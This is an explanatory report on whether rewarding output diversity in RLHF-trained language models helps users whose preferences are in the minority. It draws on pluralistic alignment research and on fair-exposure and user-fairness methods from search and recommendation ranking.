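# Does rewarding output diversity serve minority preferences?

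## What is being rewarded, and who counts as a minority

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first to continue text and then to give answers that people like. For the later stage, developers collect judgements from many people and pool them into a single training signal. Pooling loses little when people agree, but when they disagree, training on the pooled signal tends to push the model towards what the larger group likes. In the extreme case, which researchers call preference collapse, the answers that a smaller group prefers almost vanish. Several research groups have proposed adding a reward for varied output to the training objective. Such a reward can make a model's answers more varied, but testing whether it helps the people whose preferences lost out first requires defining what is being rewarded and who counts as a minority.

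### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a text-continuing model on example questions and answers so that it responds to requests. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to the choices. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this procedure, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

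Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for who made each choice, so each response gets one score. The model treats disagreement as noise around that score, whether it comes from a careless click or from a settled conviction shared by a fifth of the population.

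The last step treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the probabilities have moved. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and without it the policy ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, targets the same objective without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one component of a longer post-training process, which also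 includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF still handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, so disagreement between users is most likely to matter there.

### What a diversity bonus adds

On its own, the reward term favours whichever response scores highest. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how the policy usually converges on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) links the same concentration to opinion, since stronger optimization can amplify the majority views already in the preference data.

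A diversity bonus is any term in a training objective that rewards variety in outputs. One common form uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses. Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and highest if every response is equally likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits the usual penalty for departing from the reference model into two terms with separate weights. One rewards entropy, and the other discourages responses that are improbable under the reference model. A developer can then increase the reward for entropy without weakening the other term.

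Another form compares sampled responses with each other. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to decide which responses to a prompt mean the same thing, then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. In its example of four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three and gets a diversity value of 2/3. The remaining two are unlike any other joke in the batch and get the full value of 1. Because the method multiplies the scores, an unusual but poor response gets little reward.

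The two teams want variety for different reasons. Li and colleagues want better brainstorming and storytelling, and more exploration during training on mathematics problems. Their argument does not involve users with minority preferences. Slocum and colleagues share some of those aims but also make an argument about representation. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide between education, a basic income and tax cuts. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage fails to reflect that range of views, and may reinforce the dominant one if enough people read its answers. They argue that an entropy bonus can restore probability to the other answers. Because both teams use the word "diversity", readers could easily mistake better brainstorming or exploration for evidence that a model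 represents minority views.

### Wording, viewpoints and people served

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to contrast users who would like a reply that affirms their faith with users who would like a secular one. Suppose 80% of the users who send this prompt want a secular response, A, and 20% want a religious response, B. A third response, C, partly satisfies both groups. It might offer general consolation and mention prayer as one source of strength among others. Each group values its own response most, C somewhat less, and the other group's response least. The prompt doesn't indicate which group the user belongs to.

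A model's output could vary here only in wording, as in ten paraphrases of A. It could vary in viewpoint, the position a response expresses, by sometimes producing A and sometimes B or C. Or the variation could serve more people well, which depends on the mourners and can't be determined from the text alone.

Measuring variety in wording can miss a loss of variety in meaning. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for quality alone, its number of semantically distinct answers on a novelty benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences hardly moved, from 93.9% to 92.8%. Sampling randomness is also an unreliable measure of variety in values. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, across 21 models and found no consistent relation between it and the range of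 values the responses expressed.

A response can also be diverse while including viewpoints that the relevant population does not hold, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. If a model offered the mourners Stoic, astrological and nihilist consolation in turn, its positions would vary widely, but the religious fifth would be no better off.

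### Minorities of opinion and demographic minorities

In this report, a minority group means the users whose preferences on a given prompt differ from those of most users, whether or not they share a demographic trait. Membership depends on the prompt, so someone in the religious 20% on the grief question may agree with the majority on how to lay out a recipe. That 20% may include people from every ethnic group and age band, and members of one ethnic minority may split between A and B in about the same proportions as everyone else.

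The evidence suggests that demographic labels are often a weak guide to what an individual prefers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different kinds of information about a person predicted that person's ratings. Demographic details generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was informative. Grouping raters by short written descriptions of their values, inferred from earlier ratings, predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. For toxicity judgements, two of these value-based groups were enough to retain 60% of the usable information about raters. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer less human-like responses, with no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.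 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide differences over traditional and secular values within each country.

Demographic groups do sometimes differ, though. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how people of different ages, ethnicities and political affiliations ranked a set of models. Age made the largest difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Demographic data may therefore reveal a real division that a developer would otherwise overlook, but may still miss most of the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster inferred statistically from people's choices can also predict comparisons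 well without corresponding to any stable community.

### Utility for a group and exposure for a view

Once the groups are fixed, there has to be a measure of what each one gets. Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, defined one for search and recommendation, and it carries over to language models almost unchanged. The group-conditional utility of a policy is the expected value of a sampled response to a member of the group:

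$$U_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim g,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,v(u, y)\,]$$

The utility of group g is the average value that a randomly chosen member u gets from a response y sampled from the policy. Overall utility is the average of these group utilities weighted by group size, so it can be high even when a small group is served poorly.

A model can match a population's overall opinions and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, where one chooses an option 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still reproduces the overall fifty-fifty split but gets both groups badly wrong.

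Exposure is the share of users' attention that an item or viewpoint receives. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) treats it as a scarce resource that a ranking allocates, since people look mostly at the top of a list. A common assumption is that attention at position j falls off as 1/log(1 + j). For a chatbot that gives one response at a time, a response's exposure is its probability. When a single answer mentions several views, exposure depends on how much of the reader's attention each view gets, which is harder to determine.

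Exposure is measured for items or views, so Response B gains as much exposure from a secular reader as from a religious one. Only the religious reader gets much out of the response, and that difference shows up in utility, which is measured for each person.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making models serve people with conflicting values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms of it in *Position*, a roadmap toward that goal.

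An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, possibly within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This approach suits advice, where seeing several positions may help people deliberate, but it creates false balance if developers misjudge which answers are reasonable. In the grief example, response C comes closest to this approach. It is a compromise that offers something to every reader, though perhaps nobody gets quite what they wanted.

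A steerably pluralistic model follows a stated perspective faithfully. If the mourner mentions a church, the reply should be B. When this works, religious users need only say who they are to get around a secular default. But training can weaken this ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of six cultural value divides, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested during training whether the models could still take the other side when instructed. The models were highly steerable in both directions at first, but became harder to steer towards the untrained side as training continued, even on topics absent from the training data. In most failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost steerability. Developers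 of real products would normally mix such a one-sided signal with many others, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure the damage in any deployed model.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each response as often as a reference population would, a rule known as proportional sampling. Here it would answer 80% of requests with A and 20% with B. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach for simulating or surveying a population, but they also note some difficulties. Someone must choose the population, common but harmful opinions appear in proportion to their popularity, and randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A further drawback for the mourner is that the reply is chosen at random, without regard to who is asking.

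A plain diversity bonus targets none of these. It includes no list of reasonable views, no stated perspective to follow and no reference population. It may bring an over-concentrated policy closer to the population's spread of opinion, but it would keep rewarding more spread after the policy had passed that point. Under the objective that Dierking and colleagues propose, the developer instead specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the policy near that target.

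### Variation relative to an objective

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the objective. Dhingra sorts tasks into four contexts. Where the aim is factual correctness, variation counts as error or hallucination. Where it is safety, developers want the same behaviour however a user phrases the request. Where it is usefulness and engagement, as in creative writing, variation is mostly welcome. Where it is fair representation, uniformity amounts to erasing people. One query can fall under several contexts. A person asking how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about drug interactions, consistent avoidance of dangerous doses, and a varied set of treatments to consider.

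The grief prompt involves a conflict of this kind. Fair representation favours a policy that produces both A and B, but usefulness to the person writing depends on that person's preferences. Dhingra observes that in open-ended dialogue, responses should differ between users but stay consistent with each user's own preferences. A religious mourner who asks twice and gets B and then A does not benefit from the variety. The framework exposes such conflicts but does not provide a way to resolve them.

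If a diversity bonus is meant to help people with minority preferences, it should be judged by whether their group-conditional utility is higher under the policy trained with the bonus than under the policy trained without it. More exposure for B with no gain for the religious users would be token representation. If their utility does rise, the majority's utility still has to be checked. Sorensen and colleagues use the economists' term Pareto improvement for a change that leaves every objective at least as well met and some objective better met. Applied to groups of users, it means that at least one group gains and none loses. A bonus might achieve that, but it might instead take utility from the 80% to give to the 20%, which some people would defend and others would not, or it might lower utility for both groups.

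## How fair ranking shares exposure across many results

Most tools for measuring exposure come from research on search engines and recommendation systems, where job applicants, landlords or news sites compete for places on a list. Researchers ask whether each item gets its fair share of attention. Viewpoints in a language model's output compete in a similar way, so the same tools can show whether training has squeezed out a minority viewpoint, though they show less about the people who hold it.

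### From a small gap in relevance to a large gap in attention

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) uses the term position bias for readers' habit of looking mostly at the top of a list. It cites earlier work in which the top positions still drew more clicks after the results were randomly reordered. Search engines have traditionally ordered results by the probability that a user will find each one relevant. This order gives the average user the most utility, but it turns even the slightest difference in relevance into a difference in position.

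Singh and Joachims give the example of a site that shows employers six applicants for a software job. The three men are relevant to 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women to 77%, 76% and 75%, so the men take the top three places. Under the usual assumption that attention falls off logarithmically (base 2) down the list, the average man gets an exposure of 0.71 and the average woman 0.39. Singh and Joachims report this gap as 30%, which is close to the difference between the two averages. The average woman gets 45% less exposure than the average man, although their relevance differs by only three percentage points. If every employer sees the same list, the women get less exposure each time.

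### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims propose several fairness conditions. The most relevant one here requires exposure to be proportional to merit, which they measure by average relevance:

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{\text{Merit}(A)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{\text{Merit}(B)}$$

Suppose that item A is relevant to 52% of users and item B to 48%. The first place on the list gives an exposure of 1 and the second gives 0.63. If A always comes first, it gets 1.92 units of exposure per unit of merit (1/0.52), while B gets 1.31 (0.63/0.48). No fixed order gives both items equal exposure per unit of merit, but randomly varying the order can do so on average. The two places provide 1.63 units of exposure in total, so A should get 0.85 and B 0.78. The system achieves this by putting A first 59% of the time and B first 41%.

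For longer lists, Singh and Joachims compute how likely each item should be to appear in each position to give users the most utility while meeting the condition. In the job example, the ordinary ranking gave the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women, and the constrained ranking brought that ratio to 1. Even a stricter rule that gave both groups equal exposure lowered the utility score by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031, and the proportional rule lowered it less. But the applicants were almost equally relevant. If the women had been relevant to only 1% to 3% of employers, the equal-exposure rule would have produced the same ranking but reduced utility much more.

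Exact proportionality is sometimes impossible. If A is relevant to 80% of users and B to 20%, proportionality would give A 1.30 units of exposure, but even first place provides only 1. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) therefore uses a one-sided condition, which only prevents the item with more merit from getting more than its share.

### Amortized fairness over a series of rankings

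Biega and colleagues reach a similar goal without fixing probabilities in advance. They judge fairness on totals over a series of rankings, which they call amortized fairness. An item that gets too little attention in one ranking can make up the shortfall in a later one. For each item i, they add up the attention it has received so far, A_i, and the relevance it has shown so far, R_i. Both quantities sum to 1 across the items in each ranking, so they are directly comparable. Unfairness is the total gap between them:

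$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i |A_i - R_i|$$

The same two items, A with a merit of 52% and B with 48%, can also share exposure when users see only the top result, as on a ride-hailing app that offers one driver. If A ranks first, it has received 1 unit of exposure and deserved 0.52, while B has received none and deserved 0.48, so the total gap is 0.96. If B ranks first next time, both have received 1 and the total gap falls to 0.08. After 25 rankings, the gap is zero if A has ranked first thirteen times and B twelve. If A had ranked first every time, the gap would be 24.

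Putting a less relevant item first makes that ranking worse for the average user, so Biega and colleagues add a quality limit. Each time a query arrives, their algorithm looks for the order that minimises the accumulated gap among those with at least a fraction θ of the original quality. Quality is the sum of the results' relevance, with less weight for lower places. In this example, putting B first keeps about 0.91 of the original quality, so B would get its turns at the top under a limit of 0.9 but not under 0.95.

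In their synthetic tests, each with 100 items, the effect of re-ranking depended on how relevance was spread across the items. When all the items were equally relevant and only the top place got attention, unfairness under the ordinary ranking grew steadily, by 1.98 per ranking according to the formula. With re-ranking, it returned to zero every 100 rankings, after each item had been on top once. When relevance fell in even steps down the list, re-ranking still reduced unfairness with limits below 0.8, though less than with no limit. When relevance fell exponentially, re-ranking left the order unchanged with any limit of 0.5 or more.

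The researchers also used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944 listings), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' review scores as the measure of relevance. They repeated one ranking 20,000 times for each city, again assuming that only the top place got attention. Review scores were close together and often tied, so the algorithm could rotate many listings through the top place with little or no loss of quality. With loose quality limits, unfairness came close to zero once per full rotation. For Geneva, a rotation takes 1,728 searches, and a listing may not reach the top until most of them have passed. In some runs with tighter limits, unfairness began to climb again partway through, because the algorithm considered only 100 candidates at a time and sometimes could not promote any of them.

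### Expected exposure under randomized rankings

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, return to random orderings and judge each query separately. An item's expected exposure is the average attention it would receive if the system answered the same query many times:

$$\epsilon_d = \sum_{\sigma} \pi(\sigma \mid q)\, \gamma^{\text{rank}(d,\sigma)}$$

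The sum runs over all possible rankings σ, weighted by the probability π that the system produces each one for query q. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly attention fades, and ranks start at zero. Under their principle, items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. Any fixed ranking of equally relevant items violates this. With γ = 0.5 and two such items, a fixed order gives them exposures of 1 and 0.5, while choosing the order by coin toss gives each an expected 0.75. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a public competition in fair search that adopted this approach. Entrants returned several rankings for each query, and the organisers scored the average exposure of the documents' authors.

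Diaz and colleagues split the distance from the ideal into two parts, how unequal the exposure is and how much of it goes to relevant items. A fixed ranking can score perfectly on relevance while being as unequal as possible. A complete shuffle makes exposure equal but is useless, because irrelevant documents get as much attention as relevant ones. For rankings between these extremes, the researchers compared random swaps with Plackett-Luce sampling, which fills the ranking from the top by drawing each item at random from those remaining, with better odds for higher scores. At every level of inequality they tested, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more of the exposure on relevant items than random swaps did.

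They also trained ranking models on 10,000 web queries and summarised the trade-off in a single score, where higher is better. The baseline was ordinary training followed by random sampling. Adding a target of equal exposure among equally relevant pages to the training objective raised the score only from 0.229 to 0.238, so random sampling did almost as well. Adding a target of equal exposure among three groups of pages, defined by how heavily other pages linked to them, raised it much more, from 0.112 to 0.178.

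### When good and bad queries cancel out

Diaz and colleagues judged queries one at a time because a system that balances its totals across queries can compensate an item with exposure on queries where the item does not belong. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that attention can also be harmful. Suppose two dentists are equally relevant to the searches "good dentist" and "bad dentist", and each search has one visible place. If one dentist appears for the first search and the other for the second, each has received the one unit of attention they deserved, so the measure used by Biega and colleagues gives an unfairness of zero. Balagopalan and colleagues call this fairwashing, meaning that the rankings look fairer than they are.

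Their main fix is to multiply both attention and relevance by the polarity of the query, a score from −1 for a damaging search to 1 for a favourable one. The first dentist's total becomes 1 and the second's −1. Both deserved zero, since half a unit of good attention offsets half a unit of bad, so the unfairness is now visible. They also compare how attention is spread across queries as well as its average, and they judge a system by its worst-treated individual, because a sum over everyone can hide one person's large loss.

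Taking polarity into account changed every fairness measure the researchers tested, though not always in the same direction. On 57 recruitment queries from the job site Xing, unfairness between men and women was 16% higher on a measure based on averages and 40% higher on one that included variance, but 90% lower on a third that compared whole distributions. This test is illustrative, since the researchers had to assume the polarity scores and treat all candidates as equally relevant. In a test with about 6,200 doctors and 60 queries, focusing on the worst-treated individual cut the largest individual gap by 70%, compared with 28% for the method of Biega and colleagues. But it slightly increased the total gap, while the older method, which minimises that gap, reduced it by 6%.

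A language model could create the same false impression of fairness. It might mention religious views about as often as the population holds them, but mostly in answers about extremism and seldom in answers about grief. A total over all prompts would look fair. The developer could detect the imbalance by measuring each prompt separately and recording whether the view appeared as an option or as a warning.

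### One response as a ranking with one visible place

Rankings and language models are mathematically similar. Plackett-Luce sampling fills the first place in a ranking by a softmax draw, a random choice in which an item's odds grow exponentially with its score, and language models choose each word the same way. A ranking that stops after the first place is a policy that picks one response. In *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) developed a method that trains ranking systems on almost any objective written in terms of exposure, including penalties for unequal ratios of exposure to relevance. A developer could in principle give a language model a similar objective. However, their experiments cover lists of documents, and a developer would first have to sort a model's open-ended responses into viewpoints.

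When users see only one response, the view it expresses gets all the exposure. In the grief example, the religious reply B, which 20% of users prefer to the secular reply A, can get its fair share only over many samples. If merit is the share of users who prefer a reply, the fair policy is to sample each reply in proportion to that share. A minimum quality requirement like that of Biega and colleagues would obstruct this. Judged by average relevance, B has about 0.2 of the quality of A, so any minimum above that would permanently exclude B.

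The analogy fails because fair ranking was designed to protect the items being ranked. An Airbnb host, for example, benefits from being seen by any guest who might book. In the grief example, giving a viewpoint its fair share of replies doesn't ensure that those replies reach the users who want them. If a policy ignores who is asking and produces B for 200 of 1,000 requests, on average 160 of those replies go to secular users and only 40 reach the 200 religious users.

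A single user also sees too few samples for the totals to even out. A religious mourner who asks once has an 80% chance of not getting B, and one who asks three times still has a 51% chance of never seeing it. For search engines, Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random choice to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query gets the same ranking. This makes the system less confusing, but under the same rule a mourner who first got A would get A every time.

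*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) tracks this by recording expected exposure in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. An item's column can have a fair total even if the item is shown to the wrong users. In an example from *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking* (Yang, Xu and Ai, 2023), three items have the same average relevance, 0.70, across three users, so each deserves equal exposure. The paper's method gives the top place to item A for the first user, C for the second and B for the third, with relevance scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70. If the first two users swapped items, every item would keep the same exposure, but those users' scores would fall to 0.60 and 0.55. Yang and colleagues can avoid this worse allocation because they assume that the system has each user's preferences in advance, which the grief prompt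 does not provide.

### Fair exposure for the sources of an answer

An answer that draws on several documents can present more than one viewpoint. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component passes the top few documents it finds to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. This makes position bias abrupt, because a document just below the cut-off gets no exposure.

In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2025) tested whether randomizing the order of search results would harm the answers. They combined three search methods with four language models and ran the twelve systems on seven personalisation tasks. For each query, they sampled 100 rankings and gave the language model the top five documents from each. With mild randomization, answer quality matched or exceeded that of the fixed ranking for all twelve systems on a writing task based on news articles, and for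 eight of the twelve on a classification task based on academic papers. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Near-complete randomization significantly lowered quality in 21 of the 24 combinations of system and task.

Kim and Diaz then used a separate model to judge which documents supported each answer. Fairer search results generally led to fairer use of sources in the answers. But the language models used fewer of the documents as the rankings became more random. Where most documents were only marginally useful, the models' reliance on a few good ones could also create new inequality.

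Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, examined exposure for demographic groups using 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from 48 fields, half of them about women. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, used five retrieved biographies to name role models and influential people in each field. Tikoo ran 80 trials with each of four ranking methods. The standard method ranked biographies by relevance, and the stochastic method added randomness, following Kim and Diaz. The forced-exposure method aimed to give women about half of the five places. The representative stochastic method adjusted the random draw as it built the list, aiming to give women half of the exposure after accounting for position.

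| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure in search results | Women's share of cited sources | People named with a correct citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women's share of the citations followed their share of the search results under every method, so exposure carried through to the answers, at least for one small model reading 100-word extracts. Randomness alone did not help women because it left the underlying relevance scores, which favoured men, unchanged. Tikoo measured whose biographies the model cited, not whether the people asking found better role models.

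Both methods with an explicit target raised women's share. Forced exposure kept the citations as accurate as before, but women received only 29% of the exposure because many of their biographies ranked in lower positions. The representative method corrected for position but overshot its target, with women making up 63% of the cited sources. It was also less accurate, which Tikoo attributes to promoting less relevant documents. Almost two in five of the people named in its answers lacked a correct citation.

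## Why diverse rankings can still fail a group of users

Fair exposure concerns how a system treats the items on a list. Wang and Joachims compared it with two goals that concern the people reading the list. User fairness means dividing utility equitably among groups of users. Diversity, as search researchers usually define it, means covering the different intents, or reasons, people have for typing the same query. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and a diverse list includes results for both. Wang and Joachims proved that covering more intents does not always serve more groups, and that the most diverse policy can leave a whole group with no utility.

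### Averaging before or after the concave function

In their model, each user has one intent, which the system cannot observe, and user groups differ in how common each intent is. The utility of a ranking σ for someone with intent i is

$$U(\sigma, i) = \sum_d e(\sigma(d))\, r(d, i)$$

Here r(d, i) is the relevance of item d to that intent, and e(σ(d)) is the attention that goes to the item's position. A group's utility, U_g(π), is the average of this quantity over the group's intents and over the rankings that the policy π produces. User fairness is then

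$$UF(\pi) = \sum_g \rho_g\, f\big(U_g(\pi)\big)$$

where ρ_g is the group's share of all users. The function f is increasing and concave, which means that extra utility always counts for something but counts for less as utility rises. The logarithm is an example. A gain for a badly served group therefore adds more to the score than an equal gain for a well-served group of the same size.

Diversity also uses an increasing concave function, written here as h:

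$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim \pi,\; i \sim \text{all users}}\big[\,h\big(U(\sigma, i)\big)\,\big]$$

The user fairness formula adds up scores for groups of people, while the diversity formula averages over intents and has no term for who belongs to which group. User fairness also averages over all the rankings a group might see before applying the concave function, whereas diversity applies the function to each ranking separately and then averages.

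The order matters whenever a policy involves chance. Suppose two groups of equal size have one intent each, and f and h are both the square root. One policy chooses with equal probability between a list worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and a list with those values reversed. Each group gets 0.5 on average, so user fairness is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A policy that always shows a mixed list worth 0.5 to both groups has the same user fairness. Its diversity is also 0.71, but the random policy's diversity is only 0.5, because every list it produces is worthless to half the users.

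Judging each list separately suits people who search only once. But it gives a system no credit for serving one group in one list and another group in the next, and sometimes alternating is the only way to serve both.

### When only one result is visible

Wang and Joachims's proof uses a counterexample of this kind. Suppose half the users of a music service want jazz, half want folk, and users look only at the top result. The jazz album has a relevance of 1 to jazz fans, and the folk album has a relevance of 0.9 to folk fans. Each album has no relevance to the other group.

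If the jazz album comes first, half the users get 1 and half get 0, so diversity is ½h(1) + ½h(0). If the folk album comes first, diversity is ½h(0.9) + ½h(0), which is lower for any increasing function h. A policy that alternates between the albums scores between these two values. The diversity-maximising policy therefore always puts the jazz album first. Folk fans are half the users, but they get zero utility because their best album is slightly less relevant to them than the jazz album is to jazz fans.

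User fairness leads to a different choice. If f is the logarithm, the best policy shows each album half the time, which gives jazz fans an average utility of 0.5 and folk fans 0.45. Folk fans then do nearly as well as jazz fans, but overall average utility falls by 5%, from 0.5 to 0.475.

The concave function normally favours a list that gives a little to each intent over one that gives a lot to a single intent. But when only one place is visible, no list can cover both intents, and this is enough to cause the failure. If the second place received half as much attention as the first, folk fans would get 0.45 even when the jazz album came first.

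The example also depends on having no compromise album. If there were a jazz-folk album with a relevance of 0.4 to everyone, a diversity objective based on the square root would always choose it, because 0.4 for everyone scores higher than 1 for half the users and 0 for the rest. User fairness based on the logarithm would still favour alternating, which gives both groups more than 0.4 on average. A good compromise response would have the same effect for a chatbot that gives one response at a time.

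### What each objective guarantees

Wang and Joachims use a larger example to compare the objectives. The example has two user groups of equal size. In the first, 60% of people have one intent and 40% have another. Everyone in the second has a third intent. Three places on the list get equal attention, and each intent has enough highly relevant items to fill all three. The results below follow from their numbers if both concave functions are logarithms, with a tiny constant added in the diversity formula to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

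| Objective | Utility of first group | Utility of second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| User fairness | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Diversity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising average utility fills the list with items for the second group, because that group's intent is the most common. Maximising diversity gives each intent one place, and the first group does better than under any other objective in the table. User fairness serves both groups but never shows anything for the 40% of the first group with the less common intent, since items for the other 60% raise the group's average faster. A group can therefore receive a fair total while some of its members get nothing.

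If users see only one result, the diversity-maximising policy always picks one that matches the second group's intent, and the first group's utility drops from 1 to 0. The same objective can be the best or the worst for a group, depending on how many results people see.

The researchers worked out which guarantees hold in general. The last column below covers Pareto efficiency. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy would give one user group more without giving another less.

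| Objective | Some utility for every user group | Some utility for every item group | Each list covers as many users' intents as possible | Pareto efficient for user groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | No | No | No | Yes |
| Item fairness | No | Yes | No | No |
| User fairness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diversity | No | No | Yes | No |

Item fairness here means maximising utility while keeping exposure proportional to merit. A "no" means the guarantee fails for at least one ranking problem, but the table does not show how often this happens in practice. A "yes" in the first three columns holds only if the function is chosen suitably. User fairness protects every group if f penalises very low utility heavily enough, as the logarithm does, but with a nearly linear f it would behave much like maximising average utility.

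The "no" for diversity in the last column means that maximising it can make some users worse off without benefiting any other group. Suppose 90% of people in every group want thrillers, 10% want documentaries, and each item a user wants is worth 1 to them. If a list has two equally visible places, two thrillers give each group an average utility of 1.8, while one thriller and one documentary give 1. A diversity function that heavily penalises zero utility selects the mixed list, so every group's average falls. This loss depends on the assumption that a second thriller is worth as much to a thriller fan as the first. If it is worth much less, the mixed list may be better for the group.

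### The film experiment

Wang and Joachims also compared the objectives on 100 films from five genres, treating each genre as an intent. A film's relevance to people who wanted its genre was its average IMDb rating minus 6, and its relevance to everyone else was zero. The larger of two user groups, labelled male and making up 60% of users, wanted romance or comedy 75% of the time and action, thrillers or science fiction 25% of the time. The smaller group, labelled female, had the reverse proportions. Each sample contained 15 randomly chosen films to rank, and the attention a film received was proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The scores below are averages over 50,000 samples.

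| Objective | Average utility | User fairness | Difference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.518 | 1.447 | 0.071 | 1.016 |
| User fairness | 1.498 | 1.476 | 0.022 | 1.052 |
| Diversity | 1.428 | 1.390 | 0.038 | 1.214 |

The researchers converted the user fairness scores back into units of utility. A score of 1.390 means the actual division is as good, according to the chosen function, as one in which both groups get 1.390. The difference between average utility and user fairness therefore indicates how unequal the division is.

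Maximising diversity reduced the difference between the two groups' utilities from 0.071 to 0.038. But average utility fell by 6%, and user fairness ended up lower than under the policy that ignored both diversity and fairness. Maximising user fairness reduced the inequality further and lowered average utility by only 1.3%.

These averages do not include each group's utility, but they allow a rough estimate. If they came from a single ranking problem in which the majority was better off, the average-utility policy would give the majority about 1.79 and the minority 1.11. The diversity policy would give them 1.62 and 1.14, so the majority would lose 0.17 and the minority would gain 0.03. Someone who cared only about the worse-off group would slightly prefer the diversity policy to the average-utility policy, even though the diversity policy has a lower user fairness score. The user-fairness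 policy would give the two groups 1.65 and 1.26, which is better for both than the diversity policy.

The estimate is uncertain because the real scores average over many different sets of films. When the researchers varied the groups' sizes and tastes, maximising diversity sometimes worsened the minority's disadvantage and sometimes overcorrected it. The diversity and user-fairness policies also differed more as the number of intents increased.

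The film ratings are real, but the researchers invented the users and chose each group's tastes arbitrarily. No one watched a film or judged a list. The researchers also used a diversity function that falls very steeply near zero, so the policy gave up a lot of relevance to avoid neglecting any genre. A less steep function would probably have reduced relevance less, as would a diversity bonus, which does not maximise variety alone.

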